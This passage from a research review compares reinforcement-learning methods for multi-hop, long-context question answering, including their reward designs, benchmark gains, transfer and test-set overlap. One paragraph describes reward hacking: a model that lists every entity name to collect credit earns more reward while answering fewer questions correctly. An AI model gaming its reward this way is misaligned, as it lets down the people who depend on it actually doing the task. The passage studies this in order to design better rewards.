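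The screen matters because the rewards can't correct for a question with a shortcut. If the Pohamba passage alone were worth 0.9, finding the Nujoma passage would add almost no reward, so training would not teach a model to look for it.

MAVEN raised the LongBench v2 scores of Llama-3.1-8B from 29.9 to 36.6, Qwen2.5-14B from 38.0 to 43.5 and Qwen3-30B from 43.7 to 48.8. With the same training questions and only an outcome reward, the three models scored 32.0, 38.8 and 43.5, so the outcome reward barely changed the scores of the two larger models.

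A simpler step reward, based on how well the model's chosen passages match the marked gold passages, added only about one point to the outcome-only scores. Giving the model MAVEN's list format and telling it to explore, without MAVEN's separate rewards, hardly improved on that. Most of MAVEN's remaining gain of 3 to 4 points therefore seems to come from rewarding individual changes to the list. In a test on Qwen2.5-14B, removing the reward for adding evidence hurt the score most, and removing the reward for dropping evidence left the most distractors in the final list.

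### Rewarding the right names: LongTraceRL

LongTraceRL generates new questions instead of taking them from the three datasets, because Lin and colleagues wanted longer chains. Their program follows links between Wikipedia articles for eight steps and has a language model write a question whose answer is a detail of the last article. The question must paraphrase names and dates so that a model can't find the answer by matching words.

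The distractors come from records of a search agent. The agent tries each question five times, and the program discards questions that the agent never answers correctly. For each remaining question, the program takes one successful record and first adds to the context the pages that the agent opened but didn't cite in its answer, because they looked relevant enough to read. Pages that only appeared in search results fill the remaining space, up to 128,000 tokens.

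Lin and colleagues checked how often a distractor mentions something from the true chain. The table also gives Qwen3-4B's average score on five long-context benchmarks after training with each kind.

| Source of distractors | Share that mention an entity in the chain | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 1% | 55.7 |
| One search with the question | 15% | 56.7 |
| Agent's records, pages drawn at random | 42% | 57.4 |
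| Agent's records, opened pages first | 50% | 59.0 |

MemAgent and LoongRL pad their contexts mostly with random material, so by this measure their distractors are the weakest kind. All four versions of LongTraceRL's training set use the same questions and reward.

Under that reward, a judge model decides whether the answer is right, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A right answer earns 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for the share of the chain's entities that the attempt names, relative to the best attempt in the group.

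Suppose three of eight attempts are right and name eight, six and four of the eight entities. They earn 1, 0.925 and 0.85, and subtracting the group average of 0.35 leaves signals of +0.65, +0.58 and +0.50. The attempt that skipped half the chain is still strongly reinforced, so this reward only slightly discourages shortcuts when a group contains both right and wrong attempts. The reward matters more when all eight attempts are right, because an outcome reward would then give no signal, while the reward for naming entities still separates the attempts. Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, would magnify small differences between them.

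Wrong answers earn nothing because a model could otherwise exploit the reward by listing every name it sees. When Lin and colleagues gave the credit for names to wrong answers too, the average score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, and the model earned a higher total reward while getting fewer answers right. LongR and MAVEN reward steps in wrong attempts, but this seems less risky because their rewards depend on how informative the evidence is, whereas listing names is easy.

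### Rewarding the answer or the steps

All three papers trained a model on the same questions with only an outcome reward. LongTraceRL's scores are averages over five benchmarks, while the other two papers' scores are for LongBench v2.

| Method and base model | Before | Answer only | Answer and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongR, Qwen3-4B (fine-tuned) | 25.7 | 30.4 | 35.4 |
| LongR, Qwen3-8B (fine-tuned) | 26.6 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
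| MAVEN, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| MAVEN, Qwen2.5-14B | 38.0 | 38.8 | 43.5 |
| MAVEN, Qwen3-30B | 43.7 | 43.5 | 48.8 |
| LongTraceRL, Qwen3-4B | 53.3 | 53.7 | 59.0 |
| LongTraceRL, DeepSeek-R1 distilled to 8B | 42.7 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| LongTraceRL, Qwen3-30B | 60.5 | 62.3 | 63.7 |

Step rewards beat the outcome reward in all eight rows, though no single row is strong evidence. LongR's advantage of 3.4 points on the 8-billion-parameter model is about 17 of LongBench v2's 503 questions. LongR's team tested the same trained model with three random seeds and got scores from 35.8 to 37.8, but a second training run might differ more. Lin and colleagues report the best of the checkpoints they saved during training, which tends to inflate scores. Each team also designed the method it was comparing with the outcome reward. Still, eight results in the same direction from three teams are hard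 to explain by chance.

LongTraceRL's experiments also suggest that the reward mattered more than the distractors, at least for Qwen3-4B. The model scored 55.7 with random distractors and the step reward, compared with 53.7 with the hardest distractors and only an outcome reward.

LoongRL produced large gains with only an outcome reward, but Wang and colleagues started from models that did not yet reason at length in writing, and tested them largely on the datasets they had trained on. When Lin and colleagues trained three models that already reasoned in writing on LoongRL's data, the average stayed at 53.3 for the 4-billion-parameter model, fell from 42.7 to 40.1 for the 8-billion one and rose from 60.5 to 63.3 for the 30-billion one. An outcome reward therefore seems to help models that are still learning to reason step by step much more than models that already do.

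Higher scores don't show that the trained models chain their hops more often. The most direct evidence comes from MAVEN's test on 150 held-out questions from the three datasets, in which Gao and Marttinen measured the share of gold passages in the model's final list. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share rose above 85%, and the list contained far fewer distractors than under the simpler step reward. This shows that the model collected evidence better, but testing whether its answers depend on all of that evidence would require comparing the two kinds of training by BNR.

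## Does the training carry over, and can the same data serve as the test?

Training on multi-hop questions reliably raises scores on other questions of the same kind. The gains are smaller on other long-document tasks, and the evidence is mixed on whether models trained on short chains learn to follow longer ones. Most training papers also test on a dataset used for training, which makes it hard to tell better reasoning from familiarity with the questions. Nearly all of the models are again small, so the comparisons matter more than the scores.

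### From short chains to longer ones

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, tested whether a model that can answer single-hop questions can teach itself longer ones. They first trained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on 1,024 single-hop steps from MuSiQue, with reference answers. Three more rounds followed, on 512 two-hop, 512 three-hop and 512 four-hop questions. In these rounds the models had no reference answers and made their own labels:

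1. The model answers the first step of the question's decomposition. For "When did the state where Michael Schwerner died become a right to work state?", it answers "Mississippi".
2. The program inserts that answer into the next step, and the model answers "1954".
3. The program keeps the label if every answer is short and occurs in the passages or the question.
4. Training then teaches the model to reply "1954" to the original question, without the steps.

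In a comparison run, the models labelled each question by answering it in a single step. The test was MuSiQue's 2,417 development questions, which the models had to answer immediately, without the decomposition. The table gives exact-match scores.

| Model and condition | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, after single-hop training | 22.4 | 24.0 | 21.4 |
| 2B, after all three rounds | 33.8 | 32.4 | 30.4 |
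| 2B, after single-hop training, with the steps supplied | 50.5 | 48.9 | 36.8 |
| 9B, after single-hop training | 43.1 | 39.2 | 38.3 |
| 9B, after all three rounds | 59.2 | 50.3 | 51.5 |
| 9B, after single-hop training, with the steps supplied | 63.4 | 55.7 | 43.9 |

The models finished 11 to 17 points ahead of the comparison run, which made little progress. Their four-hop scores had already risen in the first two rounds, when training covered only two- and three-hop questions. So training on questions with fewer hops helped the models answer questions with more.

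The training may not have taught the model to follow longer chains, however. If the 9B model followed every hop, its 59.2% on two-hop questions would mean it got each hop right about 77% of the time, and it would score about 35% on four-hop questions. It scored 51.5%. Even before the three rounds, its scores barely changed with the number of hops, much like those of the 2021 model that read all 20 passages at once. Longer questions contain more clues, so a model can improve on them by getting better at finding the answer without following the whole chain.

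The labels support the same conclusion. By the last round, 70.5% of the 9B model's four-hop labels were right, but about half of these correct labels had at least one step whose answer differed from the reference. Some of those answers differed only in wording and were counted as mismatches because the check on the steps did not accept aliases. But the model also sees the original question and all the passages in the last step, so it can often recover from an earlier mistake or do without the earlier step.

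Wrong labels limited the gains. In the first round, 45% of the 2B model's labels and 65% of the 9B model's were right. Most of the errors came at the final step, so the models had usually found the bridge entity but then misread or missed the second passage. After training, the smallest model still scored well below what it could reach when given the steps. On two- and three-hop questions, the 9B model did better when given the steps than after training, but not on four-hop questions, where four separate answers all had to be right.

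The same paper used short computer programs to test the effect of longer chains separately from that of unfamiliar parts. Shin and colleagues taught a model 119 text-processing commands one at a time, then trained it on sequences of two to four commands, keeping 30 of the commands out of those sequences. The model also improved on sequences of five and six commands. Accuracy was 88% on sequences of commands that had appeared in the training sequences, 73% with one held-out command and 46% when every command was held out, although the model still knew each of them individually.

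Combining facts from memory appears to generalise even less. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, small models that had read two-hop statements about a group of invented people correctly answered up to 76% of new two-hop questions about that group, but about 1% of the three-hop questions. The models had to answer immediately, without passages, so the result is weak evidence about models that can write out their steps.

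Training directly on long chains can be difficult too. In *Omne-R1* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model scored 71.2% on questions with one or two hops after reinforcement learning on such questions, and 28.9% on longer questions after training on those. Training on a mixture lowered the score on short questions by about 14 points, to 57.5%, and raised it on long ones by about three, to 32.1%. Starting with easy questions and moving to harder ones did not help. *Omne-R1* does not report how the model trained on short chains scored on long ones, which would test carry-over directly.

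*HopChain* (2026) tested whether long chains help in training, using questions about images. On five other benchmarks, a model trained on full chains averaged 70.4, compared with 66.7 for one trained on only the second half of each chain and 64.3 for one trained on only the last hop. Training on full chains therefore helped more, although the full questions also contained more text and more to look at.

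### Does it help to teach the steps?

Training on annotated evidence has long brought small gains. Training HotpotQA's 2018 baseline on the supporting facts as well as the answers added about 2 points of F1. In 2026, the simpler of Gao and Marttinen's step rewards, given for picking out the gold passages, beat the answer reward alone in all nine comparisons (three models on three long-context benchmarks), but only by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

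Training models to imitate correct solutions has a weaker record. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on worked solutions to questions about fictional people. The models got better at those questions but not at real ones. When the same team used reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer, the gains did carry over to real questions. The models' written reasoning also came to contain more correct intermediate answers, so models can learn better steps without anyone grading them. Gao and Marttinen also fine-tuned their models on 2,000 worked examples before reinforcement learning, which changed LongBench v2 scores by between −1.5 and +0.6 points. But those examples were meant only to teach the format, whereas worked examples accounted for most of QwenLong-L1's gain.

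A model trained on text that writes out the bridge entity may also not learn to answer without writing it. In the study of invented people, models whose training text always named the bridge entity answered 2% of two-hop questions correctly when they had to reply immediately. Models whose training text left it out reached 54% or 71%, depending on the format. The best result, 76%, came from mixing the two kinds of text.

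Supervised steps seem to matter most when a model never reaches the right answer on its own. Shin and colleagues gave a small model strings of letters to transform through five successive operations. Under reinforcement learning alone, it never produced a correct answer and so never received a reward. Another copy first trained briefly on step-by-step labels that the model had made by doing one operation at a time. Only 77% of these labels were right, but reinforcement learning then brought this copy to 19.2% accuracy with half as much generated text. On Python programs, where reinforcement learning alone already made progress, the same preparation led to about the same accuracy with half the computing resources.

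When a model fails all eight attempts at a four-hop question, the question's decomposition can help the model start learning. But on questions the model already answers some of the time, the steps have helped only modestly.

### Carrying over to other tasks

LoongRL shows in the most detail how gains shrink as the test material becomes less like the training data. Wang and colleagues trained on padded questions from all three datasets, then tested on those and on other material. The table shows the change in score, in points, from the untrained model. The first two rows are averages over the datasets they cover.

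| Test | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, padded | +28.6 | +24.0 |
| Questions on stories and scientific papers | +15.8 | +16.7 |
| LongBench v2, all questions | +5.0 | +7.0 |
| LongBench v2, code only | +2.0 | +6.0 |
| LongBench v2, several documents only | −1.6 | +4.0 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens | +7.4 | +6.3 |
| Short maths problems | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| Following instructions | −0.3 | −2.6 |

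The gains on stories and scientific papers are evidence of transfer, since neither was in the training mix. The gains on LongBench v2 are much smaller. Its questions are multiple choice with four options, so lucky guesses shrink any measured improvement by about a quarter, but that is far too little to explain the difference. The 7B model's score fell slightly on questions about several documents, the kind closest to its training. The code test has 50 questions, and the gains on it amount to one more right answer for the smaller model and three for the larger.

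The models trained on texts of about 16,000 tokens and still improved at 128,000, so the training seems to carry over to longer inputs. But 1,024 of the training tasks imitated RULER's retrieval tasks, so the RULER results are a weaker test of multi-hop training. The training mix also included 5,000 maths problems, so the maths scores show that the recipe preserved the models' maths ability, but not whether multi-hop questions improve it.

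Gao and Marttinen's control runs come closer to a null result. When models were trained on their mixture of questions with only an answer reward, scores changed by between −0.7 and +2.1 points across the nine comparisons on LongBench v2, RULER and LongReason, a benchmark that expands short reasoning problems into long texts. The largest of the three models got slightly worse on all three benchmarks. Training with the full set of step rewards improved the handling of long documents, but scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test made up of short problems moved by less than 1.5 points, up for two models and down for one.

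One experiment, in *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), did find a large effect on mathematics. Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of simple maths problems when each came in one message, but 65.9% when the user revealed the problem over several turns, partly because the model stuck to guesses it had made too early. The team made 1,000 such conversations from HotpotQA questions and trained the model to respond at the end of each as a frozen copy of itself did when it saw the whole question at once. This raised accuracy on the multi-turn maths problems to 76.7%, compared with 82.5% after training on 6,000 maths conversations.

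HotpotQA produced about two thirds of the gain with a sixth of the data and no maths. But the frozen copy is no better at maths than the original model, so the training mostly helped the model use an ability it already had. The model learned to wait for all the information and reread it. Single-hop questions might teach that just as well, but the experiment did not include them as a control.

Transfer in the opposite direction looks stronger. Kabra and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on four sets of program-generated problems, about fictional people, arithmetic, family trees, and truth-tellers and liars. The training improved scores on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and two other multi-hop datasets. After training on the problems about fictional people, the smallest model's F1 rose by 56% to 131% relative to its starting value, although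 large relative gains are easier when the starting score is low. According to *h1* (2025), models trained on chains of grade-school maths problems also improved on long-context benchmarks, and beat models trained on the same kind of problem one at a time.

These results give some support to the idea that models learn something general from chaining. They also weaken the case for training on these three datasets in particular, because material with no real facts in it works too. Kabra and colleagues found that training on real multi-hop questions gives higher scores on such questions, but some of that advantage may come from a better grasp of natural language, and some from familiarity with the datasets.

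### Who tests on what they trained on?

The table lists the main tests in twelve papers from 2025 and 2026. Two of the papers, *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *S³-R1* (2026), have not come up before; both build on Search-R1's method of teaching a model to search. "All three" means HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

| Method | Trained on | Tested on |
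|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | HotpotQA, Natural Questions | All three, Bamboogle |
| ReSearch | MuSiQue | All three, Bamboogle |
| *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation* | HotpotQA | All three, Bamboogle |
| *S³-R1* | MuSiQue | All three, CofCA |
| QwenLong-L1 | 200 MuSiQue questions, other tasks | All three, other long documents |
| MemAgent | Mostly HotpotQA | Padded HotpotQA |
| LoongRL | All three, maths, retrieval | All three, stories, scientific papers, LongBench v2, RULER |
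| Shin and colleagues | MuSiQue | MuSiQue |
| MAVEN | All three, another long-document set | LongBench v2, LongReason, RULER |
| LongR | Questions padded by MemAgent's method, QwenLong-L1's set | LongBench v2 |
| LongTraceRL | New questions about Wikipedia | Five long-context benchmarks |
| Kabra and colleagues | Fictional worlds, maths, logic | All three, CofCA, SynthWorlds-RM |

At least eight of the twelve tested on a dataset they had also trained on. They used different questions for training and testing, but those questions can still have a lot in common.

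HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA test models on questions in the same style as their training questions. HotpotQA's development questions were drawn at random from the same pool as its hard training questions, so the same crowdworkers wrote both, with the same habits. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, the training and test questions come from the same templates. LoongRL's 7B model gained more on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on HotpotQA or MuSiQue. A model that has seen thousands of "Which film whose director is younger" questions has learned which facts to look for before it reads the passages, and what a reference answer looks like.

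Many questions can share a passage or an answer, so MuSiQue's official split prevents training and evaluation questions from sharing gold passages or single-hop questions. Even so, Shin and colleagues removed 22 training questions that matched a development question or one of its steps. In their programming test, no whole test sequence appeared in training, but 83% to 99% of test sequences with three or more commands contained a pair of neighbouring commands that the model had practised.

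**Known facts.** A held-out split hides questions, and does nothing about facts that the model learned from Wikipedia before anyone fine-tuned it.

Testing on a second Wikipedia dataset only partly shows whether training carries over. A model that trains on HotpotQA and improves on 2WikiMultiHopQA has not memorised the second dataset's templates, but it has been trained to find short factual answers in Wikipedia text, and some of the same articles may appear in both datasets. A large training set also doesn't guarantee that a model learns to combine facts from several passages. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation* uses all 90,447 questions in HotpotQA's training split, but about a fifth are "train-easy" questions, most of which need only one passage.

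Familiarity may account for less of the gain than these objections suggest, though how much is uncertain. On the three datasets, the existing 14B model that had learned to reason in writing without LoongRL's training already scored 17 points higher than the untrained one. So about 17 of LoongRL's 24 points were achievable without practice on these questions. The other seven include the effects of both familiarity and LoongRL's method.

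### When double use is reasonable

If a model trains on HotpotQA and doesn't improve on LongBench v2, it may have learned nothing, or it may have learned to connect passages in a way that doesn't help with contracts and code. Testing on data close to the training set is useful because only such a test can distinguish these cases. Gao and Marttinen's control runs leave the question open, because their test on 150 held-out multi-hop questions measured which evidence the models collected, not how many questions they answered correctly.

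The datasets also come with marked evidence, which made that measurement possible, and researchers can vary the hop count and the passage list one at a time. Shin and colleagues could trace their models' errors to particular steps only because MuSiQue supplies the answer to every step. A benchmark of uploaded documents has none of these features. A close test is therefore useful for finding out what training changed, provided that the paper also includes a distant test and the close test meets some conditions.

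The test should include longer chains than the training did. Shin and colleagues met this condition partway through their experiment, before the four-hop round. Kabra and colleagues also tested on question difficulties and fictional worlds that their models had not seen in training. Training on all lengths and reporting one average, as LoongRL does for MuSiQue, can't show whether training helped on longer chains.

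The people, places and passages in the test should also be absent from the training data. Methods that train only on MuSiQue and test on its official development set mostly meet this condition because of the dataset's design. Kabra and colleagues meet it fully, since their fictional people can't appear in a Wikipedia question. Training on a mix of datasets removes MuSiQue's protection, because its split doesn't account for passages that also occur in HotpotQA. Tests with invented facts, such as CofCA, also help prevent models from answering from memory, which they may still do when new questions are about famous people.

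Experiments on trained models still need a deletion test, which removes one gold passage at a time, as Tao and colleagues did with untrained models. This would show whether a model's new right answers depend on the whole chain. Suppose training raises accuracy from 34% to 66% but BNR stays at 27%. The model then answers many more questions correctly, but its right answers depend on each passage no more than before. If BNR rises too, the model has probably learned to use more of the evidence. The comparison works best on questions rebuilt with invented names and competing chains.

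Wang and colleagues, Gao and Marttinen, and Shin and colleagues did not run such a test on their trained models. Gao and Marttinen came closest, but they used their screen for shortcuts only to choose questions, not to check the trained models' answers. The screen makes it more likely that their models practised chaining, but their accuracy scores can't show whether the models kept doing it on the test questions.
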